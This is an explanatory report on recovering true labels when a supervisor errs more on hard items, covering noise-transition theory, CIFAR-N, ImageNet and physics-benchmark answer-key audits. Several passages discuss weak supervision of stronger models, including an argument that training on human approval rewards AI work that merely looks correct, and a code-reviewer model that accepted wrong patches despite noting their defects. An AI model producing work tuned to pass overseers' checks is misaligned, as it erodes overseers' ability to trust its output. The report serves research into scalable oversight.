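# Whether human errors on hard inputs break the anchor-point and irreducibility conditions for recovering true labels

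## Recovering true labels from a supervisor who makes mistakes

Learning with noisy labels is the part of machine learning that deals with training data in which some labels are wrong. The learner trains on items, such as photographs, medical scans or written claims, that have been labeled by a supervisor, which may be a person or a weaker model. Nothing in the data marks which labels are wrong, and the learner has to work out each item's true label, meaning its correct class, from this data alone.

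Mistakes spread evenly over all items do little harm because they average out, but mistakes with a pattern are worse because a learner with enough data learns the pattern too. A natural pattern for a human supervisor is to err more often on hard items. Some methods for recovering true labels have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions about how the supervisor errs and how the items are distributed. The question is which of those assumptions hold, and which are still useful, when the mistakes are concentrated on hard items.

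### A reviewer and 1,000 claims

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer reads 1,000 claims and accepts or rejects each one. There are four kinds of claims, which the learner can tell apart by features such as subject matter or length.

| Number of claims | Share the reviewer accepts | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 98% | 392 | 8 |
| 400 | 2% | 8 | 392 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

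Assume these shares are exact, as if there were unlimited claims of each kind, so there is no sampling error. The learner then has only the information in the table. The table doesn't show what fraction of the claims of each kind are true, and more than one set of fractions would be consistent with it.

### The equation that links true labels to the supervisor's labels

Given an item's features *x*, the clean posterior *p*(*x*) is the probability of each true label, and the noisy posterior *q*(*x*) is the probability of each supervisor label. In the claims example, *q*(*x*) is the acceptance rate, which is 0.98, 0.02, 0.60 or 0.40. A learner can estimate the noisy posterior by pooling items with similar features, even when the supervisor labels each item only once.

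The goal is to estimate the clean posterior, the probability of each true label given the features. The best guess at an item's true label is then the most probable class. If the features don't determine the true label, no method that uses only the features can be expected to do better than this guess.

Between the two posteriors stands the transition matrix *T*(*x*), the table of probabilities that a true label of one class is recorded as each class. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the supervisor writes *j* when the true label is *i*. (Some papers swap the rows and columns.) Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, write the link as

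*q*(*x*) = *T*(*x*)ᵀ *p*(*x*)

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. To find how often the supervisor writes a given class, take each possible true class, multiply its probability by the chance that the supervisor would write the given class for it, and add up the results.

With only two classes the equation becomes short enough to solve by hand. Let *p* now be the probability that a claim is true and *q* the probability that the reviewer accepts it. Let *e*₊ be the rate at which the reviewer rejects true claims and *e*₋ the rate at which the reviewer accepts false ones. Then

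*q* = (1 − *e*₊) · *p* + *e*₋ · (1 − *p*)

and anyone who knows both error rates can turn this round:

*p* = (*q* − *e*₋) / (1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋)

The formula fails only when the two error rates add up to one. In that case the reviewer accepts true and false claims equally often, so the labels carry no information.

The true matrix is enough to recover the clean posterior, but a slightly wrong one may not be. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example in which the correct matrix yields a probability of 0.30 for the fourth class and 0.25 for the third. Changing two entries, by about 2% of the matrix's total size, lowers the fourth class to 0.26 and raises the third to 0.28, so the item is assigned to the wrong class.

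### What the errors may depend on

In the simplest model, symmetric noise, the supervisor errs at the same rate on every input, and a mistaken label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. With two classes and an error rate below one half, the supervisor is more likely to accept than reject a claim that is more likely true than false. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner can ignore symmetric noise and still find the best classifier.

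Class-conditional noise lets the error rate differ between classes but keeps the transition matrix the same for every item. For example, a reviewer might reject 10% of true claims and accept 25% of false ones, regardless of topic or difficulty. Most of the theory assumes this kind of noise. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) still describes the assumption as standard in the literature and cites work in which it performed well even where the noise may have varied from item to item.

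Under instance-dependent noise, the matrix varies from item to item. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) links this variation to the characteristics and difficulty of individual examples, so two items of the same class can have quite different chances of a wrong label. Difficulty-correlated errors are the case where the error rate is higher on items that are harder for the supervisor.

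### Why the labels alone do not settle the truth

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) defines unknowns as identifiable if any two different settings of them produce different distributions of observations, so the distribution determines them uniquely. For a single item, the unknowns are the transition matrix and the clean posterior, and the observation is the supervisor's label.

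In their own example, the condition fails. Suppose the reviewer accepts 70% of claims with certain features. These claims may all be true, with the reviewer wrongly rejecting 30% of them. Or only 70% may be true, with the reviewer rejecting 10% of the true ones and accepting 23.3% of the false ones, which gives the same acceptance rate (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7). Reviewing a million more claims of the same kind would only confirm that rate, not show which explanation is correct.

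Under both explanations, the best guess is that a claim is true. The ambiguity still matters somewhat, because every rejection is a mistake under one explanation, while three claims in ten are false under the other. A worse explanation also fits the same data, in which every claim is false and the reviewer wrongly accepts 70% of them. The best guess would then be that a claim is false, but the learner couldn't tell this from the reviewer's judgments.

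With two classes, each kind of item has one known number (its acceptance rate) and three unknowns (the clean posterior and two error rates). With *K* classes, there are *K* − 1 known numbers and *K*² − 1 unknowns, so ten classes give 9 known numbers and 99 unknowns. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls identifying instance-dependent noise generally ill-posed unless the learner has strong inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some explanations over others.

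The same paper shows that identifiability is not the only obstacle. Feng and colleagues trained neural networks on image data, using a standard correction method with the true transition matrix. Accuracy rose early on, then fell back to that of a network trained without correction. They attributed the fall to the network memorising individual wrong labels, which is a problem of finite data. Non-identifiability would remain even with infinite data.

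Assuming class-conditional noise reduces the number of unknowns, but not enough to recover the true labels. In the claims example, separate error rates for each kind of claim give twelve unknowns and only four known acceptance rates. Common error rates reduce the unknowns to six, which is still two too many. For a smaller example, suppose there are two kinds of item, with acceptance rates of 70% and 30%. A supervisor who never errs would produce these rates if 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second were true. A supervisor who errs 30% of the time on everything would also produce them if the first kind were all true and the second all false. Each supervisor has a single matrix for all items, so the noise is class-conditional in both cases, and we can't tell them apart from the acceptance rates.

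*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) gives a general construction that blends a small share of one class's feature distribution into the other's and adjusts the supervisor's error rates to compensate. The observed data would have exactly the same distribution as before. Within limits, one can therefore assume more overlap between the classes and fewer mistakes by the supervisor, or the reverse, and fit the data equally well.

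There is also a mirror-image solution that swaps "true" and "false" and treats the supervisor as wrong wherever the original solution treated it as right. Liu and colleagues allow for this by defining identifiability only up to a relabelling of the classes. The usual way to exclude it is to require that the two error rates add up to less than one, which means the supervisor accepts true claims more often than false ones.

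### What the three assumptions are meant to add

Assuming one error rate per class lets the learner apply what it finds out about the supervisor's errors on some items to the rest. The learner can get the error rates directly from the supervisor's labels on anchor points, which are items whose features make the true class certain. Mutual irreducibility, the condition that neither clean class distribution contains a positive share of the other, rules out the blended distributions in Zhang and colleagues' recipe, leaving only one explanation of the supervisor's labels.

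Only the assumption about error rates concerns the supervisor. Anchor points and irreducibility concern the items and their true classes, so a supervisor's mistakes cannot make either condition false. But if the error rate varies with difficulty, these conditions may no longer be enough to recover the true labels.

### Supervisors weaker than the model they train

For most of its history, this problem arose from cheap labelling, and someone could have found the true labels by paying for better annotators. That is no longer possible when the supervisor is the best judge available and the learner is more capable still. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) argues that people will be in this position with superhuman models, and simulates it by training a large language model on labels from a much smaller one. The paper notes that the small model's errors are instance-dependent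 and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

The large model usually did better than its supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches with true labels. More recently, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models in seven days, and that a group of Claude agents then recovered 97%.

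These results do not contradict the arithmetic above, because a pretrained model brings knowledge that is not in the labels. Burns and colleagues hoped that the supervisor would only need to draw out what the strong model already knows. This adds the assumption that, among the explanations that fit the labels, the model will settle on the truth rather than on "whatever the supervisor would say". They warned that future models will probably represent human behaviour well enough to make imitation easier to learn than the truth. Computing the recovered gap also requires the true labels, which Burns and colleagues consulted many times while refining their methods, but which a supervisor at the limit of human ability does not have.

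How much can turn on the missing key is clear from a construction in Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. Two supervisors give numerical scores to the same items, and a student model trains on the scores. Li and Cai describe two possible worlds in which everything observable without true labels is identical. In one world a student of the first supervisor has a mean squared error 1 point higher than the supervisor's own, and in the other world 3 points lower. Any procedure that works without checked labels, meaning labels known to be true from a source other than the supervisor, will misjudge whether training helps at least half the time in one of the two worlds, even with unlimited data. (Li and Cai's word for checked labels is "anchors", which has nothing to do with anchor points.)

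Experts already make such mistakes in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by specialists. Every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at these questions had been marked wrong. The model was at fault in 8 cases. In 4 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the other 86 the question or its reference answer was defective. Because the audit covered only questions the model had failed, 86 out of 98 overstates the defect rate for the whole exam. But a model trained on those marks would have been penalised on exactly these questions.

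Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *TheoPhysEval*, which used 50 unpublished research problems, each with a solution from the expert who contributed it. They first counted several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as errors. When they went back to the experts and worked through the disputed problems again, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' own solutions. After correction, the model had 49 of the 50 right.

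## How errors follow difficulty, and the evidence that they do

Chandra and colleagues asked their physicists for the hardest problems they could devise, so a few wrong solutions are unsurprising. Establishing how a supervisor's error rate changes with difficulty in general is harder. It requires true labels, a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the labels being tested, and preferably several judgements of each item, and few studies have all three.

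### Two meanings of "hard"

An item can be hard for the supervisor even though its features determine the answer. For example, a program may contain a subtle bug that a reviewer would find by tracing the code line by line but misses when in a hurry. The clean posterior is then close to 0 or 1. Other items are hard because their features don't determine the answer. A photograph may be too blurred to tell whether it shows a wolf or a dog, however carefully the supervisor looks, so the clean posterior is not close to 0 or 1.

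In the claims example, the 100 claims that the reviewer accepts 60% of the time could be hard in either sense. All of them might be true, and the reviewer wrong about 40. Or 60 might be true and 40 false, and the reviewer might get every one right by knowing things about each claim that the learner's features leave out.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls an item "impossible" if the item lacks the information needed to determine a label, and reserves "ambiguous" for tasks with unclear instructions. Better instructions can resolve ambiguity but not impossibility. The paper cites a finding that managers of annotation projects often treat all disagreement as error, although large-scale disagreement more likely means that the task is ambiguous or impossible.

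Expert questions can be unclear in this way too. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem from the physics benchmark CritPt in which the solver must find the energy of a magnetic system without being told which of two standard conventions applies. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. After an expert specified the convention, the problem had a single answer.

Which kind of difficulty an item has therefore depends on what counts as its features. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on bugs that are wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as a function that interpolates interest rates linearly where the convention is log-linear. Nothing in the code reveals the mistake, so the correct answer is undetermined if the features include only the code. If they also include the specification, the answer is determined, and a reviewer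 who misses the bug has made an error.

### Three patterns of error

When the features do settle the answer, a supervisor's errors on hard items can follow several patterns.

In the mildest case, the error rate rises on hard inputs but stays below one half. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to look for mistakes in solutions to competition mathematics problems. People had already marked the faulty steps in these solutions. The model found 93.5% of the mistakes when the final answer was wrong, and 83% when a correct final answer made them harder to notice.

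On other items, the usually-wrong ones, the supervisor is wrong more than half the time. In the clearest example, the supervisor is the program that generated the answer key for RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of tax calculations. The program left out a rule, given in the benchmark's instructions, that one line of the calculation may not fall below zero. When *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) added the rule, 27 of the 300 answers changed. On those 27 items the program would make the same mistake every time it ran.

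Supervisors can also make one-sided errors, accepting flawed work more often than they reject sound work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught fewer than half of the planted errors (44%) and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. A catch required a clearly low agreement score, so the experts may have had doubts about some of the errors counted as missed.

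All three patterns can produce the same acceptance rate. Each row below is a possible explanation for why the reviewer accepts 60 of the 100 claims.

| Pattern | True claims among the 100 | True claims the reviewer rejects | False claims the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 100 | 40 of 100 | (no false claims) |
| Usually wrong | 0 | (no true claims) | 60 of 100 |
| One-sided | 25 | 1 of 25 | 36 of 75 |

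The reviewer's majority verdict, which is to accept, is the best guess only in the top row.

### Human labels on small images

The most thorough test of whether human errors depend on an item's features uses CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide and high, each officially labelled as one of ten classes. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images, with three workers per image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority of three was wrong 9% of the time. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one worker labelled each image and 40% of the labels were wrong. The new labels for both datasets make up CIFAR-N.

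The workers' mistakes were concentrated on some images. If every image had the same chance of a mistake, and the workers erred independently, all three would have been right on about 56% of the CIFAR-10 images. In fact, all three were right on about 60%. Part of this concentration comes from the classes, since workers confused trucks with automobiles far more than most other pairs. Class-conditional noise allows for such differences between classes, so Wei and colleagues needed to test whether errors were also uneven within each class.

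They first trained a neural network on the official labels and used its internal representation of the images to sort each class into five clusters of similar images. For each cluster, they counted how often workers had chosen each label. Under class-conditional noise, these frequencies should be the same in all five clusters, apart from chance. To measure how much variation chance alone would produce, they generated artificial labels with the same average transition matrix as the human ones but no dependence on the image. The human frequencies differed from the artificial ones far more than two sets of artificial frequencies differed from each other, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

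That number somewhat overstates the evidence, because the ten repeats behind it used the same human labels and slightly altered versions of the same images. It still seems safe to conclude that errors vary within a class. However, the test does not measure difficulty, and would give the same result if workers erred more on some group of easy pictures. Wei and colleagues offer indirect evidence that errors follow difficulty. They found that neural networks memorised the human mistakes more readily than artificial ones at the same rate, and they attributed this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

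Even at their small size, the images must contain a good deal of information that the workers didn't use, because a standard network trained on the official labels is more accurate than they are. The network gets 93% of new CIFAR-10 images right, against about 82% for a single worker. On CIFAR-100, the network scores 77% and the workers 60%. Some of the gap comes from labelling habits, however. CIFAR-100 has photographs of a man holding a flatfish, with the official label "flatfish". Workers tended to answer "man", which is also true of the picture but counts as an error, whereas a network can learn which label the dataset uses.

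### How much of the error belongs to the item

Wei and colleagues could show that errors vary with the image, but not how much of the variation comes from the images and how much from the workers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing to separate the two. They write the error that annotator *i* makes on item *j* on occasion *t* as

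*ε*ᵢⱼₜ = *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *β*ⱼ is the difficulty of the item, *ρ*ᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency to err, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ covers passing influences such as tiredness. These terms add to the log-odds of a mistake, so the same increase in difficulty raises the error rate by different amounts for different annotators.

Chew and colleagues fitted the model to VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their answers. Two months later the same annotators judged all the answers and explanations again, without knowing whose they were. The researchers took the consensus as the true label and counted departures from it as errors.

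Items accounted for most of the variation, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions. On the fitted scale, the error rate is about 18% for a typical item and about 32% for an item one standard deviation harder. If difficulty follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, a typical annotator would be wrong more than half the time on about 2% of items.

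What makes the items hard is less clear. Sentence length and vocabulary overlap between the two sentences barely predicted errors. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the same annotations. The ninefold figure is therefore partly circular, because items on which annotators disagree will show more departures from the consensus.

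Chew and colleagues also tried defining an error as an answer that the annotator later rejected. The variation between items almost disappeared (a standard deviation of 0.05), while the variation between annotators grew to 1.19. Many annotators who had disagreed with the consensus evidently stood by their answers two months later. They may have been repeating a mistake, or the sentences may have allowed more than one reading. The model can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because its difficulty term covers both error-prone and ambiguous sentences.

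### When failure is a sign of a wrong label

An item that good models get wrong may be mislabelled rather than hard. Makers of benchmarks therefore risk collecting labelling errors when they keep only the questions that current models fail. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often this happens in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two teams had relabelled these images by hand, and the more recent relabelling found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the images and selected the 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong original label.

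It would be easy to conclude that ImageNet's labellers were wrong about 61% of hard images. But a classifier gets an image "wrong" whenever its answer differs from the label, including when the label is the mistake. Guo puts the effect in a formula,

*θ* = *π* · *c* / *f*

where *θ* is the share of wrong labels among the images that all the classifiers miss, *π* is the share of wrong labels overall, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that all the classifiers miss, and *f* is the share of all images that they all miss. With *θ* at 61%, *π* at 11.1% and *f* at 3.8%, *c* comes to about 21%. The corresponding share for correctly labelled images is below 2%.

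These rates would produce the 61% even if the labellers' mistakes had nothing to do with difficulty. If 111 of 1,000 images were given a wrong label at random, the images that every classifier misses would be about 23 of the 111 and about 15 of the other 889. These 38 images would look hard, and 23 of them, or 61%, would have a wrong label.

Few of the images that all the classifiers missed were hard in the intended sense. Only 11% had a correct label, showed a single labelled object and contained nothing that any classifier named correctly. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. The exact numbers depend on the choice of relabelling, since the two disagree about 14% of the labels. By the older one, 15.7% of all labels are wrong, compared with 69% among the images that all the classifiers missed. Guo found a similar effect in a benchmark of questions about pictures. For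 19% of all questions, fewer than half of the annotators supported the official answer, but this rose to 66% among the questions that six models all failed.

Correct labels can also be mistaken for errors when a model finds the items hard. Software that searches for mislabelled items typically trains a model and flags the labels in which the model has little confidence. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with a small artificial dataset in which one class made up 10% of the data and each class had five wrong labels. The software gave its lowest trust scores to the rare class, because the model was unsure of that whole class. After the researchers adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy, the software flagged items from both classes.

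### Measuring difficulty without the label

One solution is to make the items harder on purpose. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* does this by adding blur, fog, noise and other damage to CIFAR-10 images and using four neural networks to label the results. Since the researchers chose the damage, they know how severe it is without looking at any label. Under one kind of visual noise, the error rate was 21.5% at the mildest of three levels and 49.2% at the middle one. The researchers also repeated some tests using only images that all four networks had labelled correctly before the damage. The mildest level of the same noise still produced an error rate of 14.4%, and these errors can only have come from the damage.

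The error patterns varied within classes in all 45 combinations of damage and severity. That alone is weak evidence, because the measure is above zero whenever any two images of a class differ. The trend with severity is more informative. The variation often stopped growing at high severity, where the networks misclassified most images in the same way, as "frog" under heavy noise and as "cat" under blur. So a higher error rate does not always mean that errors depend more on the individual item.

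Because the labellers in this experiment are networks, the researchers compared their answers with CIFAR-10H, a collection of about 50 human votes on each CIFAR-10 test image. They measured the difference using total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of label frequencies are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Mild frost, with an error rate of 10%, gave a distance of 0.13. An older benchmark that uses error-prone networks and undamaged images gave 0.18 at a similar error rate. With severe damage, the answers were much further from the human votes. The experiment shows that difficulty can cause errors, but it is a reasonable model of human error only when the damage is mild.

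For human labellers, researchers can measure difficulty by how long people take or how often they disagree. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) recorded both for 2,100 scoring decisions, each made by three annotators. The annotators split on 10% of the decisions. Response times had a median of four seconds and a maximum of over 24 hours. After some cleaning, they varied even among unanimous decisions, so they added information that disagreement alone did not provide. Disagreement is a fair measure only if it comes from people other than the one whose label is being tested. An item that everyone gets wrong quickly and confidently will look easy on both measures.

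### Answer keys of hard benchmarks

Answer keys provide evidence from a setting closer to the oversight of advanced AI, because experts wrote many of them for questions at the edge of their own ability. But most audits start from questions that models fail, so they have the problem that Guo describes. Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem for two of their six physics benchmarks by checking every question in the audit set, regardless of how the model had answered.

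| Benchmark | Questions | Defective questions or answers | What the auditors checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 100 | at least 18 | only questions the model always failed |
| PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) | 100 | at least 13 | only questions the model always failed |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) | 100 | at least 26 | only questions the model always failed |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | at least 86 | only questions the model always failed |
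| CritPt (research level) | 56 | 21 | every question |
| CMT-Benchmark (research level) | 50 | 30 | every question |

The three benchmarks at the bottom of the table, which experts wrote from scratch, have more defects than the three at the top, which draw mostly on existing exercises and exams. This fits the idea that answer keys get worse as questions get harder, but old exam questions have also had many more readers to find their faults. Not every defect is a wrong answer, either. The auditors had no access to CritPt's official answers, so the 21 defects they found there are faults in the questions, like the missing convention described above. A good part of the table therefore reflects questions without a settled answer rather than expert errors on questions that have one.

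Coding benchmarks have similar errors. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. This figure again covers only problems that a model had trouble solving. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

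Not every check finds more mistakes on harder material. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong keys, and both came from a high-school exam. A doctoral exam had none, although it contained only eight multiple-choice questions. The other rechecked questions were difficult, relied on an image or referred to another question that the models couldn't see. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, re-examined the items on which the competing systems had mostly disagreed with the human label. It found no clear mistakes, only stories that reasonable people could judge either way.

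The theoretical physics problems are the best example of experts making mistakes on questions with settled answers. But Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions were wrong, and they describe going back to the experts only where the model had disagreed. If an expert and the model made the same mistake, it would still be in the answer key.

### People and models as graders

Much of a supervisor's work is judging solutions that someone else has written, whereas an answer key needs only one solution per question. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked mathematical proofs by language models as correct or incorrect, and flagged fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports a score of 90.4% for human judges on the same corpus. If the two figures are comparable, the judges did not flag most of the doubtful verdicts. Neither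 paper reports separate error rates for easy and hard proofs.

Graders often disagree on research-level mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several people graded the answers to 43 questions from 0 to 3, and two graders gave the same mark 56.2% of the time. If each answer has one right mark, at least one of any two differing marks is wrong, so at least 22% of the marks in these comparisons were wrong. About three quarters of the disagreements were by a single point. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. According to the paper, the main graders are probably more reliable because they know their own questions better.

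*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence. It compared an automatic grader with human experts, and their average marks for 14 models correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. However, averages can agree closely even when many individual marks are wrong, and the comparison assumes the experts' marks are correct.

One-sided errors are easier to find, especially when the grader looks only at the final answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 model solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but a mistake in the reasoning. A grader with a correct key who checked only the answers would accept all 130 sound solutions and 24 of the 107 flawed ones. With a faulty key, or a rigid way of comparing answers, the bias can go the other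 way. In PHYBench, 40 of the 56 failures that Ansari and colleagues audited were correct answers that a program had rejected, for example because it did not recognise the same formula in a different form.

Reviewers sometimes notice a flaw and accept the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave several Claude models plausible but wrong code patches. In one setting, the smallest model accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had described the defect. It may have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the task, but the study did not investigate the reasons. Human reviewers may never reach the defect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of published papers, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the code in which an AI reviewer had found a serious error.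 This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that errors may be one-sided because a reviewer who skips part of the work in effect accepts it.

Some graders don't have this bias. A proof-grading model in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) scored proofs more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%. Some of the proofs it scored too high had all the expected parts in the expected order but relied on a false claim.

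*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that one-sided errors will become more common as AI systems do more research. Training on human approval rewards work that looks correct to the people judging it, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. The argument is plausible, and the proofs with a convincing structure are a small example of what it predicts, but the paper does not measure how fast the problem grows.

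### How common are usually-wrong items?

There is good evidence that programs and models usually get certain items wrong. The tax program is wrong on the same 27 items every time. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, the AI reviewer had five attempts at the function that interpolates interest rates. Each time it complained about something else and declared the code correct, so more attempts by the same reviewer would probably not have helped. This verdict counts as an error only if the features include the specification.

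There is less evidence for people. The clearest signs are in CIFAR-100, where workers mislabelled more than half of the pine trees, shrews and streetcars. The set contains 500 streetcars, but workers used that label only about 200 times, so they must have mislabelled at least about 300. Each image has only one label, however, so this gives an error rate for the class, not for any particular image. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and the published percentages imply that all three gave the same wrong label to about 0.5% of the images, or roughly 240.

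Even these may not be human errors. In CIFAR-10H, the most common human vote differs from the official label on 0.8% of the images, or about 80. Guo counts those official labels as mistakes, but someone who trusted them would have to count the same images as usually-wrong items. The votes alone don't show which reading is right, and taking the majority or consensus as the truth rules out most usually-wrong items by definition. The 2% estimate from VariErr likewise leaves out any sentence pair on which the annotators agreed on the wrong answer.

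Counting the items that experts usually get wrong would require several independent expert verdicts on each item and a true answer from another source. *IMProofBench* has several graders per question but no way to check who was right beyond their own opinions. Chandra and colleagues established the right answers afterwards but had only one expert solution to each problem, so we can't tell whether other experts would have made the same mistake.

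## The assumption that each class has one error rate

The assumption that each class has one error rate fails whenever the supervisor makes more mistakes on some items of a class than on others. It is unclear how many items experts usually get wrong, but the assumption can fail even if there are none.

### The exact condition

Class-conditional noise requires that

P(supervisor writes *j* | true label *i*, features *x*) = P(supervisor writes *j* | true label *i*)

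for every item and every pair of classes. Once we know the true label, the features tell us nothing more about which label the supervisor will write, so the transition matrix *T*(*x*) is the same matrix *T* for all items.

Errors that correlate with difficulty break this assumption by definition. If the reviewer rejects 2% of easy true claims and 40% of hard true claims, no single error rate for true claims can equal both. This is the only one of the three assumptions that such errors always break.

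The condition does allow mistakes to depend on something that is unrelated to the features, such as how well the reviewer slept.

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that noise in crowdsourced labels depends mainly on the class. The class does matter, but in the test by Wei and colleagues, errors varied within every CIFAR-10 class except automobiles. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) also concludes from a hypothesis test that the noise in real-world data is unlikely to be class-conditional.

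Language models acting as judges also break this assumption. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without seeing the reference answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how rarely the same 15 models solved it. The judges accepted correct solutions more often as the problems got easier, but how often they rejected wrong solutions showed no clear trend.

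*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that one judge from this study rejected 49% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The share of wrong solutions it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models that wrote them got stronger. So neither error rate is constant, but only the rate of rejecting correct solutions varies with the difficulty of the problem.

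### Three readings of the same labels

In the claims example, suppose the claims the reviewer accepts 98% of the time are all true and those accepted 2% of the time are all false, so the reviewer errs on 2% of these easy claims. The labels on the 200 hard claims, which the reviewer accepts 60% or 40% of the time, still have at least three possible readings.

| Reading | The 60% kind | The 40% kind | Error rate on easy claims | Error rate on hard claims | Error rate overall |
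|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all true | all false | 2% | 40% | 9.6% |
| B | all false | all true | 2% | 60% | 13.6% |
| C | 60.4% true | 39.6% true | 2% | 2% | 2% |

All three readings give the same acceptances and rejections. In Reading C, for example, the reviewer accepts 98% of the 60.4 true claims in the 60% kind and 2% of the 39.6 false ones, for a total of 60 acceptances.

In Readings A and B, the features determine whether each hard claim is true, and the votes are close because the reviewer makes mistakes. The reviewer is usually right about these claims in Reading A and usually wrong in Reading B. In Reading C, the reviewer is as reliable on hard claims as on easy ones, and the votes are close because the features don't fully determine whether the hard claims are true.

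Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the formula for recovering the clean posterior still works when error rates vary, provided that each item gets its own rates. For the 60% kind, the three readings give

- Reading A: (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.40) = 1
- Reading B: (0.60 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60 − 0.60) = 0
- Reading C: (0.60 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.02) ≈ 0.604

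The formula returns whichever reading supplied the error rates, so the learner needs some other way to choose the rates.

Assuming one error rate per class comes close to making that choice. If the two rates add up to less than one, as is usually assumed, the reviewer must accept every kind of claim at least as often as they accept false claims. Since the reviewer accepts only 2% of one kind, they can accept at most 2% of false claims, and a single error rate extends that limit to the hard ones. The 98% acceptance rate likewise means that they reject at most 2% of true claims, including hard ones. The easiest claims therefore limit how many mistakes the learner can attribute to the reviewer on the hardest ones.

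Within these limits, between 59% and 61% of items of the 60% kind must be true. Standard estimators set both error rates at the 2% limit because they estimate them from the items the supervisor labels most consistently. They therefore return Reading C even when Reading A or B is correct.

Under Reading A, the learner's best guesses are all correct, but it gives a probability of only about 60% to claims that are certainly true. Under Reading B, its best guesses are wrong on all 200 hard claims. In both cases it estimates the reviewer's accuracy at 98%, when the true figure is 90.4% under Reading A and 86.4% under Reading B.

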